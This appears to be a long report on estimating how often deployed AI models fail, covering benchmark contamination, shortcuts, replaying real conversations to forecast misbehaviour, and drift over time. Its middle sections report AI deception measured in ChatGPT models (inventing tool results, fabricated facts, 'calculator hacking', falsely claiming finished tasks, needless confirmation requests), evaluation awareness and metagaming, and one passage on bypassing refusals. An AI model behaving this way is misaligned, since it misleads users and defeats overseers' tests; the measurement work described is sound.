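This time the developer's figures held up, and two of the systems did better than Epic had reported. The original model had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. However, a hospital can't work out from a good AUC how often the model would fail there. In Michigan about seven out of eight alarms were false, and a hospital there that copied Emory's threshold would have missed more cases. The results also leave out 10 to 30 per cent of sepsis cases, because those patients met the criteria within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet. Each system had adjusted the model to its own patients, so the study is better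 evidence for adjusting and checking a model locally than for moving it unchanged between hospitals.

### When test accuracy is a good guide

Despite such cases, ordinary test accuracy often predicts which models will do better in new conditions. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared many models' accuracy on ordinary tests with their accuracy on new data, using photographs collected in new ways, satellite images and pictures of wildlife, among other tasks. In most cases, models that did better on the ordinary tests also did better on the new data, and plotting one accuracy against the other gave points close to a line. This was true across different model designs, amounts of training data and lengths of training.

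Accuracy can differ between the test and use even when the two are this closely related. For example, three models might score 80, 85 and 90 per cent on the ordinary test, and 60, 70 and 80 per cent in use. These points lie exactly on a line, so a fourth model that scores 92 per cent on the ordinary test should score about 84 per cent in use. Its failure rate in use would be about 16 per cent, twice the 8 per cent on the ordinary test. The assessor also needs correct answers for some of the new data to draw the line.

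This is compatible with D'Amour and colleagues' results. Their 50 copies had almost identical ordinary scores, so the line would predict almost identical scores on the pixelated images, and the differences they found are scatter around the line. A scatter of one point hardly matters to a company choosing between models whose accuracy differs by ten points, but it matters to the phone company because it is two fifths of the company's 2.5 per cent limit.

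Miller and colleagues also reported that the relation was weaker for some artificially degraded images and for classifying tissue samples. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that it can even reverse. If the training data contain wrong labels and many irrelevant features, models that do better on the ordinary test can do worse on new data. One explanation is that a model can fit wrong labels only by using irrelevant details, which then cause errors on other data. An assessor therefore can't assume that the relation holds for a new task.

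### Current language models

Most of these results come from models trained on one narrow task. Language models learn from an enormous range of text, which might make them less dependent on patterns specific to any one dataset. But that text may include the test itself, which is a new difficulty.

This is called benchmark contamination. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways it happens. Developers may collect the benchmark's files from the web, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions. They may fine-tune a model on similar questions and answers, or include the test on purpose to get a better score.

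Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, measured how much exposure to the answers can raise a score, using 2,048 small programming tasks. Each task had four possible answers and no way to work out the right one from the task itself. Singh trained two versions of each model on the answers to different halves of the tasks, so on every task one version had seen the answer and the other had to guess. Exposure raised accuracy by between 3.2 and 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the programming language. Rewording the tasks barely changed the gain, so rewording a question may not remove the advantage of having seen its answer. The training repeated each answer many times, so these figures can't be used to correct scores on real benchmarks.

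Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared how 47 public models, mostly from the time of Llama 2 and Llama 3, ranked on original and reworded test questions. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved by more than three places. By contrast, one model deliberately trained on the test fell 17 places on maths questions. When they replaced the reworded questions with newly written ones, the correlation was still 0.972.

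This is good evidence that contamination rarely changed the order of those models, but weaker evidence of how much it raised their scores. On one benchmark, even clean models did about 21 points worse after rewording, because the new wording made the questions harder. The phone company could use the ranking to choose a model, but not to estimate how often the model will fail. However, *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) found signs of contamination in many models, to different degrees, and concluded that similar scores may deserve different amounts of trust.

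Researchers also alter familiar problems to see whether a model can still solve them. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) recounts a 2024 finding by Mirzadeh and colleagues that adding a single clause that only seemed relevant could cut accuracy on school maths by up to 65 per cent. More recent models do better with some changes, but not all. In *SHAPE of Thinking* (2026), the small model Qwen3-8B failed on 6 per cent of competition problems after a simple alteration and 16 per cent after a hard one, though some of the altered problems may simply be more difficult.

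*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, in 13 ways. Closed models mostly held up well, but accuracy fell by an average of 53 per cent for Nemotron-7B and 47 per cent for Qwen3-30B, both open-weight models. The accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 52 per cent, but mainly because it refused to answer many of the altered problems. Whether a refusal counts as a failure depends on the requirement, as it does when the billing assistant refers a customer to staff.

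### Whether broad training removes shortcuts

*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on shortcuts in recent language models. It uses a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. In MNLI, a well-known set of such pairs, the people who wrote the contradictions often used words such as "not" and "never", so a simple program that sees only the second sentence can get 54 per cent right, compared with 33 per cent by guessing.

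The researchers removed all the nouns from the sentences, which often makes the task difficult or impossible for people. They then calculated how much of its performance above chance each model kept:

$$R = 100\cdot\frac{s_{\text{altered}} - c}{s_{\text{original}} - c}$$

Here $s$ is accuracy and $c$ is the accuracy of guessing. If guessing gives 33 per cent, a model that falls from 90 to 70 per cent keeps about 65 per cent of its accuracy above guessing. With nouns removed from the inputs, the models that answer directly kept 36 to 72 per cent of this margin on MNLI, but 14 to 29 per cent on ANLI, a set whose writers had tried to fool strong models.

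The models might have memorised MNLI, so the researchers built 368 new pairs from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Some imitated MNLI's style and others avoided its best-known clues. When the researchers removed the nouns, all eight language models kept more of their performance on the pairs in MNLI's style than on the others. When they instead left only nouns and verbs, removing words such as "not", all seven models tested this way kept more of their performance on the other pairs. The models had never seen these sentences, so memorisation can't explain the pattern.

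Yet the models didn't need the clues, since with the sentences intact they got 93 to 98 per cent of the clue-free pairs right. By contrast, the pneumonia network's AUC in Indiana got worse as the hospital became a better clue. But a small loss of accuracy can be a large proportional increase in failures. Averaged over the eight models, the failure rate was about 1.2 per cent on the pairs in MNLI's style and 4.2 per cent on the clue-free ones, more than three times as high. The exact ratio is uncertain because the sets had only 168 and 148 pairs, and the clue-free set had longer sentences.

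Other studies also find that size and breadth haven't removed shortcuts. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tested three sizes of Tülu 3, an openly documented language model, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. All three had learned accidental patterns from the examples used to train them to follow instructions, such as giving shorter replies in Malay and Indonesian. The smallest model followed these patterns most consistently, but the researchers saw no clear improvement with size. If the phone company tested such a model only in English, it wouldn't discover that Malay-speaking customers get incomplete answers.

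*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) found that language models associate certain sentence structures with certain subjects, and that this association can be used to get around their refusals. The paper described its results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 as speculative because those models' training data couldn't be confirmed, and it didn't test models that reason before they answer. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) identified 124 misleading patterns for models that also take images, and found that even leading models often relied on them. Further training on artificial examples helped with patterns that were new to the models, but reduced their overall performance.

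### Estimating accuracy without new answers

A company can easily collect new inputs, but judging the model's answers to them takes work. Estimating accuracy from the inputs and answers alone would avoid this work, but it requires assumptions.

To see why, suppose the phone company stops giving refunds to customers who cancel mid-month. Customers ask the same questions as before and the assistant gives the same replies, so the records from before and after the change look identical. But replies that used to be right are now wrong. Any calculation based only on those records must give the same failure rate for both periods, so it must be wrong for at least one of them.

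One common assumption is covariate shift, which means that the mix of inputs has changed but the rule linking each input to its right answer hasn't. If the model is also the same, so is its chance of failing on each input. The assessor can then reuse the old test results by giving more weight to inputs that have become more common:

$$\hat p_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i)\,\frac{P_{\text{new}}(x_i)}{P_{\text{old}}(x_i)}$$

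This is the importance-sampling formula, with the old inputs as the sample. For example, the phone company might have 1,000 old test conversations and find that questions about roaming charges become more common in summer.

| Question | Old tests | Failures | Old share | New share | Weight | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bill | 900 | 9 | 90% | 70% | 0.78 | 7 |
| Roaming charges | 100 | 20 | 10% | 30% | 3 | 60 |

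The old failure rate was 2.9 per cent. The estimate for summer is 6.7 per cent, and the company made it without judging any new conversations.

The method works badly when the old tests contain few examples of what has become common. If only one of the 1,000 old conversations had been about roaming, its weight would be 300, and the estimate would be about 31 per cent if that conversation failed and about 1 per cent if it didn't. With free text, the mix of conversations within a type can also change.

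The other usual assumption is label shift, which means that only the frequencies of the right answers have changed. In medicine, this would be true if sepsis became rarer but patients with it, and patients without it, looked the same as before. At the threshold Wong and colleagues used in Michigan, the revised Epic model flagged 60 per cent of visits with sepsis and 17 per cent of the others. If another hospital used the same model and threshold, and the model flagged 17.8 per cent of its visits, the Rogan–Gladen formula would give the share with sepsis:

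$$\frac{0.178 - 0.17}{0.60 - 0.17} \approx 0.019$$

That is about half the Michigan rate of 4.1 per cent, so only about 6 per cent of the alarms would be right, compared with 13 per cent in Michigan. As with the failure judge, a small error in the false-alarm rate would change this estimate a lot.

Hospitals can check the label shift assumption by comparing a model's AUC across sites. AUC doesn't depend on how common a disease is, so if nothing else differed, it would be the same everywhere. The original Epic model's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four health systems, far more than chance would explain, so the systems must have differed in more than their sepsis rates. Label shift is of little use for the billing assistant, because its answers don't fall into a few fixed classes.

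Other methods replace these assumptions with ones about the model's behaviour. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) uses the model's confidence. If a model failed on 10 per cent of old inputs, the method finds the confidence level that 10 per cent of old inputs fell below. If 18 per cent of new inputs fall below the same level, it predicts a failure rate of 18 per cent. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) uses how often different models agree, which can be measured without knowing the correct answers. Agreement on new inputs often has a linear relationship with agreement on old inputs, much as accuracy does.

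These methods worked well on many of the datasets their inventors tried, but they can fail when a shortcut makes a model confidently wrong or makes several models wrong in the same way. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) found that misleading associations in training text cause language models, including larger ones, to make consistent, confident errors that standard detection methods miss. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) prove that the best correction for a shortcut depends on the model's training data, and that in general nobody can work it out from the finished model and unlabelled inputs.

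The phone company can test its assumptions by having people judge a random sample of new conversations. If the summer estimate of 6.7 per cent is right, 200 conversations should contain about 13 failures. If they contain 30, something other than the mix of questions has changed, or the company's question types were too broad.

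## Forecasting failure rates from real conversations

A company can estimate how often its assistant fails by judging a random sample of real conversations, but only once customers are using it. A company about to switch to a new model wants to know the failure rate before the switch. The best evidence that this rate can be forecast for open-ended use comes from OpenAI's work on ChatGPT. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) replay old conversations with the new model and count how often it misbehaves.

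### Replaying old conversations

The phone company could use the method as follows.

1. It picks customer messages at random from recent conversations with the old model, and keeps each conversation up to and including that message.
2. It deletes the old model's reply and everything after it, and has the new model write a reply instead.
3. It searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
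4. It fixes the list of misbehaviours and the failure judge's instructions, then counts. The share of bad replies is the forecast.
5. After release, it applies the same judge to real replies and compares the two rates.

The sample serves as a ready-made operational profile. But the method simulates only one reply per conversation, so it misses cases where the new model's earlier answers would have led the customer to ask something else. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve their estimates.

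The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with four versions of ChatGPT's reasoning model: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for the last three versions. Eleven kinds concern either content that OpenAI forbids, such as harassment, or harmful responses to vulnerable users. The other nine are mostly forms of deception, such as inventing the results of a web search.

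None of the 20 covers an honest mistake. "Fabricated facts", for instance, counts only claims that the model's reasoning indicates are untrue. A miscalculated bill wouldn't count, so the phone company would need a different judge. The study also left out business accounts, files, temporary chats, coding agents and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. It excluded other companies' products built on these models too, which would include a billing assistant.

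GPT-5 Thinking, another OpenAI model, judged failures in both the simulated and the real replies, so a consistent bias would shift both rates together and leave the forecasts looking accurate. OpenAI had validated the judge's instructions in earlier work, but half of the 20 behaviours occurred fewer than 20 times per 100,000 replies in GPT-5.4, which is rare enough for wrongly flagged replies to distort the count.

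### How accurate the forecasts were

The table shows six of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies. "Calculator hacking" means the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
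| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Forbidden sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast that the model would misstate tool results three times as often was almost exactly right, but the forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts, so if the real rate were 10, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7.

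Across all 60 forecasts, the correlation between forecast and real rates on a logarithmic scale was 0.91. A high correlation is easier to achieve here because some behaviours are more than a hundred times as common as others, and most of the common ones stay common from one version to the next. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for a forecast that assumes nothing changed since GPT-5.2.

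Williams and colleagues tested the simulation against that assumption. For a forecast $p$ and a real rate $q$, they used the score

$$-q\ln p-(1-q)\ln(1-p)$$

where lower is better. The simulation did better on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better. Common behaviours and large misses dominate this average. A big gain on tool results almost exactly cancelled a big loss on fabricated facts, and calculator hacking accounted for most of what remained.

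The simulation was closer for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. This is some evidence that the simulation detects real changes, but an assessor can't know before release which behaviours will change that much, or therefore when to prefer the simulation.

Developers may care more about which way a rate will move. OpenAI's usual method uses "challenging prompts", real requests that made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, a kind of forbidden content became at least 1.5 times more or less common from one version to the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92 per cent) and the challenging prompts in 7 (54 per cent). Three of the challenging prompts' misses were ties, because no version produced extremist content in response to them. Without those three cases, the simulation was right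 in 9 out of 10 and the challenging prompts in 7. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 out of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16.

It is easier to forecast whether a rate will rise or fall than to forecast the rate itself, because a constant bias cancels when the assessor compares the simulated rates for the old and new models. An assessor could also use this to correct a forecast, by multiplying the old model's real rate by the proportional change in the simulated rate. For hateful content, the simulated rate rose from 14.3 to 25.1 per 100,000, which gives a corrected forecast of about 31, closer to the real rate of 39.0. But for non-violent wrongdoing, the correction would have moved the forecast from 12.0 to 8.0, further from the real rate of 11.4.

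OpenAI describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts it reports as pre-registered, but this is only partly true. The researchers registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after release but before they looked at the real rates. The first set did better than the challenging prompts by a margin that chance alone would produce about 13 per cent of the time. For the second set, the figure was 0.6 per cent, but it rose to 4.7 per cent after the researchers corrected an error that had made the challenging prompts look worse. They don't treat this result as confirmation, because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes.

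### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because people start asking different things, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model really works. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own release. Let $A$ be its simulated rate on GPT-5.2's conversations, $B$ its simulated rate on its own, and $C$ its real rate. Then

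$$\frac{A}{C}=\frac{A}{B}\times\frac{B}{C}$$

The first ratio on the right reflects the change in conversations, and the second reflects the mismatch between simulation and reality. The mismatch caused the largest errors. If the simulation had matched reality, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21, so for calculator hacking the mismatch alone was a factor of at least 8.

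The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from ChatGPT, and they say they have since fixed this. If they are right, later forecasts should be much better. For now, it is a concern that five of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were off by more than a factor of two and that all five were too low.

Tools make conversations harder to simulate realistically, because search results and files may have changed since the original conversation. Running an unreleased agent on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model to simulate the tools' responses. This model had access to the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool responses, and read-only versions of online services.

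The researchers tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used a coding agent. A judge based on GPT-5.4 had to pick the real continuation of a session over a simulated one. It chose the simulation 11.6 per cent of the time when the simulation was run without the extra information, and 49.5 per cent of the time with all of it, about what guessing would give. A stronger judge might still spot differences. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, its simulated misbehaviour rates were close to the real ones, but the paper doesn't compare its forecasts for the next model, GPT-5.5, with what happened later.

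The change in conversations mattered less, but the test covered only a small change, since GPT-5.4 came out only a few months after GPT-5.2 and people used both in much the same way. New abilities would change use more. For example, if the phone company let its assistant issue refunds for the first time, its old conversations would include few customers trying to persuade it to give a refund.

Rates also changed while a version was in use, so the rate for a version depends on when someone measures it. For the typical behaviour, rates varied more from week to week within one version than they changed from that version to the next, although the biggest changes came with new versions. OpenAI adjusted the models' instructions during these periods, so changes in what people asked may explain only part of the variation. The researchers had sampled from long periods, and concluded that using only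 the most recent conversations might have been better.

### New and rare misbehaviour

Forecasting a failure rate requires a defined category of misbehaviour, so finding new kinds is a separate problem. Calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, is the only significant new kind that Williams and colleagues know of in this period. When they later ran their automated search on a simulation of that release, it found the behaviour. They acknowledge that finding one fairly common behaviour is weak evidence about how many others the search would miss.

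After GPT-5.4's release, the researchers searched about 700,000 real conversations with it and found no new kinds of behaviour. They assumed that the search catches any behaviour that occurs at least ten times in the sample, and that there are at most ten new kinds to find. They could then be 95 per cent confident that they had missed no new kind more common than about 3 in 100,000. A behaviour at that rate would occur about 20 times in the sample, and very rarely fewer than ten. A search before release would have to use conversations with earlier versions, and the study had about 200,000 for each. With a sample that size, the rate above which they could rule out a missed behaviour rises to about 1 in 10,000. Five of the 20 known behaviours were rarer than that in GPT-5.4.

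OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A disaster that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Yet if 700 million people each had one conversation a week, it would happen about 70 times a week. Williams and colleagues suggest importance sampling for such cases, but this would miss any failure that none of the past conversations would provoke.

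### Models that recognise a test

A model shows evaluation awareness when it infers that it is being tested. It may then behave better than it would with real users. OpenAI reports that evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment tests, which check whether a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend.

Williams and colleagues used three measures of test awareness in GPT-5.2. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation came from a test or from real use. They also searched the original model's reasoning for explicit statements that it was in an alignment test, and for "metagaming", which is any reasoning about how people oversee or grade the model.

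| Measure | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy labels it a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.20–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Reasoning includes metagaming | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

The separate copy labelled 5.1 per cent of the simulated conversations as tests. On all three measures, the simulation was within a factor of 2.6 of real use. Traditional tests often had an easily recognised format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The real conversations that the copy labelled as tests mostly came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

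The first measure shows only that a model can recognise a test when asked. Metagaming is better evidence of what the tested model was doing, and it was far more common in alignment tests than in real use. But both measures of reasoning miss anything the model doesn't write down. In a forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one commenter observed that models also become suspicious when a tool returns an error or a file changes unexpectedly, in both real use and simulation. Poorly simulated tools could therefore make a model suspicious even if the conversation is real.

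The judge also relies on written reasoning to recognise several kinds of deception. OpenAI has said that its newer model GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning misbehaviour is harder to detect by watching it. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 may therefore be more reliable than similar forecasts for later models.

### Repeating the method with public conversations

OpenAI built the models, chose the categories, supplied the judge and held the data. Press accounts such as The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* repeat OpenAI's figures without checking them, and no outside group appears to have replicated the study. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*, OpenAI has since argued that decisions about AI development should draw on evidence that outsiders can examine.

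Outsiders can't see ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public set of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Participants got free access to older OpenAI models in exchange for letting researchers publish their chats. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026), who also worked on the main study, had five newer OpenAI models write a new final reply in about 100,000 of these conversations.

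This worked better than one might expect from data two to three years old. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, estimates from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private conversations. WildChat also revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at about the rate seen in real use. It was less useful for comparing versions. The estimates correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more only 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Across all five models, the estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with real rates, and 95 per cent of them were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate.

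Forecasts from WildChat were worst for six kinds of misalignment that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. Two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3 per cent were only a greeting, so the sample contains few long tasks that use tools. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger for these six kinds than for the rest. That can't be a ratio of error factors like those above, because the average factor for all eight kinds they tracked, including these six, was only 3.6. They may have compared absolute errors, which would be larger for common behaviours anyway. The forecasts also showed a significant weakness on these six under a separate score that adjusts for how common each behaviour is.

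Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning either. When the judge saw only the replies and tool use, the average factor for misalignment rose from 3.6 to 4.0, with the greatest loss on concealed uncertainty.

Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. They admit that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. A second judge produced almost the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model, so the agreement does little to rule out this bias.

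### Simulated customers

If the phone company has no suitable conversations to replay, it can have a language model play the customers. Nubank, a digital bank, did this for an assistant that helps customers whose cards haven't arrived. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) compares 1,000 real conversations with 250 simulated ones for each of four versions of the assistant that the bank had used. A language model judged every conversation on five points, such as whether the assistant checked the delivery data. The table gives the average failure rate over the five points.

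| Version | Real customers | Simulated customers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.8% | 33.1% |
| 2 | 43.7% | 55.6% |
| 3 | 36.3% | 33.8% |
| 4 | 29.7% | 30.3% |

The simulation correctly identified the best and worst versions. The correlation was 0.74, but with only four versions, chance alone would produce one at least that high about 13 per cent of the time. A simpler simulator using direct prompting ranked the best version last. The main simulation's failure rates were less reliable than its ranking. Its error for version 2 was about 12 percentage points, nearly five times the phone company's limit of 2.5 per cent.

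The simulated customers also wrote more than real ones, typically 111 words per conversation compared with 19, and sent twice as many messages. Seven of the bank's experts read 50 simulated conversations and recognised 70 per cent of them as simulated. An assistant that handles long, careful explanations well might do worse with a customer who types only "where's my card".

Nubank used the simulator to choose which versions to try on real customers. In those trials, a new assistant that covered more card services raised the share of cases resolved without human help by 4.9 percentage points over the old one, and customers were much more satisfied. The bank then ran more than 16,000 simulated conversations to compare 29 configurations of other models. The one it chose raised that share by a further 8.8 points, with no clear change in satisfaction.

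These are real improvements, but they don't show how much the simulator contributed. The first trial compared a new assistant with an old one. Nubank didn't report trying the versions the simulator had rejected, and some of those might have done just as well. Two of the study's authors work for Guardrails AI, which makes the simulator.

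## Keeping an estimate valid as the world, users and versions change

A failure rate estimated correctly in March may be wrong by June. For the billing assistant, this can happen in three ways.

- **The questions change.** The phone company starts selling family plans, and customers ask how to split a bill.
- **The right answers change.** A new tariff starts on 1 July, and replies that quote the old price become wrong.
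- **The system changes.** Somebody replaces the model, or alters its instructions, its filters, its retrieval (the software that finds documents for it to read) or its routing (which decides what server handles a request).

The measured failure rate can also change when the world, the users and the AI's version stay the same, because a stricter failure judge finds more failures in the same replies. Zhao therefore wants assessors to record the judge's version separately.

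### When the right answers change

A language model learns from text that ends at some date, its training cutoff. In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) measured how quickly the small models of that time went out of date. They trained one model on text up to September 2017 and another on the same amount of text running to the end of 2019, then tested both on new documents from 2018 and 2019. They measured perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means that a model predicts the next word about as well as if it were guessing among 20 equally likely words. On a large collection of news, the older model's perplexity was 21.3, which was 16 per cent higher than the newer model's 18.4. The gap grew as the test documents got further from the older model's cutoff, and it grew fastest for names and numbers. A model 60 per cent larger had lower perplexity but went out of date just as fast.

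The effect on answers depended on the task. When the researchers asked who held various political offices in 2019, models whose training text ended earlier were less accurate. But when they supplied a news article from 2009 and asked about its contents, a model trained on text up to the end of 2008 did as well as one trained up to the end of 2009. This is a good reason to have the billing assistant read the company's policy documents instead of relying on what the model learned in training, although someone still has to replace the tariff page on 1 July.

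*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes answers that used to be right from invented ones. When asked who coaches the football club PSG in 2026, an old Llama model answered Thomas Tuchel, a former coach. A test run while he was coach would have counted that answer as correct. An assessor also can't rely on a single knowledge cutoff date, because *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that several models have more than one partial cutoff.

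Search tools fix much of this. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, collected 225 facts that had changed after 16 February 2026, such as which club a footballer plays for. Without search, GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's lightest GPT-5.6 model, correctly answered 23.3 per cent of the open questions it attempted. With search, that rose to 93.5 per cent. The 6.5 per cent error rate with search is still well above the phone company's limit of 2.5 per cent, although the test included only questions whose answers had recently changed.

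In 53.6 per cent of its searches, Luna answered from the short extracts in the search results without opening a page. In August 2026 it wrongly confirmed that Alex Chriss was PayPal's chief executive, five months after Enrique Lores had replaced him. Across seven model configurations that received identical search results, 6.4 per cent of answers based only on extracts were out of date, compared with 1.3 per cent when the model had opened a page and cited it. Some of this difference could be due to the kinds of question for which models don't open a page. A more direct test used 50 outdated claims about sport. Google's Gemma-4-31b accepted 14 of them when it had to find the page itself, and none when the researchers put the page in its prompt. The smaller Qwen3-8B still accepted 8 out of 49 with the page in its prompt.

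Luna skipped reading in only 9.9 per cent of searches when it used the researchers' search tool instead of its own. A company can therefore change how its assistant behaves by changing the search tool, without changing the model.

Models do worse when sources conflict. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used harder questions, some of which the question writers had refined until leading models failed. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got 48.6 per cent right without search and 70.1 per cent with it. The leading models failed mainly because other pages misled them after they had found all the evidence they needed. Choosing the newest page isn't a reliable remedy, because it may be about something slightly different. For example, an assistant could give a private customer the wrong price because it has read a newer page about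 business tariffs. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) covers a related failure, in which an outdated document causes a model to get a question wrong that it would otherwise have got right.

Answer keys go out of date too. When Hu and colleagues checked the reference answers in their test sets, they traced 86 per cent of the errors to facts or web pages that had since changed. An assessor who reuses last year's test may count up-to-date answers as failures and outdated ones as successes.

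### When the questions change

The mix of requests to ChatGPT changed considerably in one year. The table combines figures from the United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* and eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Analysis of ChatGPT Usage Patterns and User Demographics* (2025), which summarise the same study.

| Use | Share in mid-2024 | Share in mid-2025 |
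|---|---|---|
| Writing | 36% | 24% |
| Seeking information | 14% | 24% |
| Technical help | 12% | 5% |
| Images and other media | 2% | over 7% |

The combined share of writing and technical help fell by 19 percentage points, so the total variation distance between the two years' profiles was at least 19 points. That distance is the most the error from using the old profile could be, and the real error was probably far smaller.

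The mix of users also changed. According to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, users with typically feminine names sent 37 per cent of the messages in January 2024 and 52 per cent in June 2025.

A change to the system can change what users ask. eDiscovery Today attributes the growth in images and other media to image-generation features that OpenAI released in April 2025. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) followed a group of users whose topics became more varied over time, especially after the release of GPT-4o. They also used ChatGPT more for health and mental health, where a wrong answer can do more harm. A rate that counts all failures equally wouldn't reflect these higher stakes.

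Trends in one product are a poor guide to trends in another. Information seeking became more common in ChatGPT, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found that information gathering fell from 22.7 to 11.3 per cent of use in WildChat, the public collection of older conversations. Users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot increasingly attempted more complex tasks. The studies used different categories and periods, but the phone company still needs its own records.

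A new mix of topics can also change the failure rate per conversation, even if the rate per reply stays the same, because longer conversations offer more chances to fail. In WildChat conversations from Australia, *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) found that translation took 1.35 turns on average, while people seeking advice or reflecting on a problem tended to have longer conversations.

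### When the system changes

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. In the best-known test, GPT-4 had to say whether a number was prime. Its accuracy fell from 97.6 to 2.4 per cent in the first version of the study, as reported in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers in that test were prime. They tried 500 composite numbers with no small factors. The March version almost always guessed "prime", and the June version almost always guessed "composite". In their view, the model's behaviour had changed but it had not lost an ability, since neither version really checked for factors.

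Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers of their own. Many of these were easy, such as even numbers, and the March version seems to have got about 70 per cent of them right. The last row of the table uses the same results to calculate how accurate each version would be on all whole numbers from 1,000 to 20,000, only 11 per cent of which are prime.

| Numbers tested | March version | June version |
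|---|---|---|
| 500 primes | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| 500 primes and 500 composites | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| All numbers from 1,000 to 20,000 (calculated) | about 73% | about 89% |

So the version whose accuracy appeared to have collapsed would have made fewer mistakes than the other version on randomly chosen numbers. Whether an update makes a system more or less reliable can depend entirely on the operational profile.

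A failure-rate estimate should measure behaviour. If the billing assistant stops giving right answers, customers are affected even if a different prompt would have produced them. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that a change in behaviour and a loss of capability can have very similar effects on users. The difference matters for the repair, since new instructions may be enough if only the behaviour has changed. The June version had largely stopped working through the problem, although the prompt told it to think step by step, and its average reply fell from 638 characters to 4.

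GPT-4's accuracy on a second number puzzle fell from 83.6 to 35.2 per cent, but it got better at questions that require several facts. GPT-3.5 improved on both number tests. An assessor therefore can't assume that a newer version is at least as good at everything.

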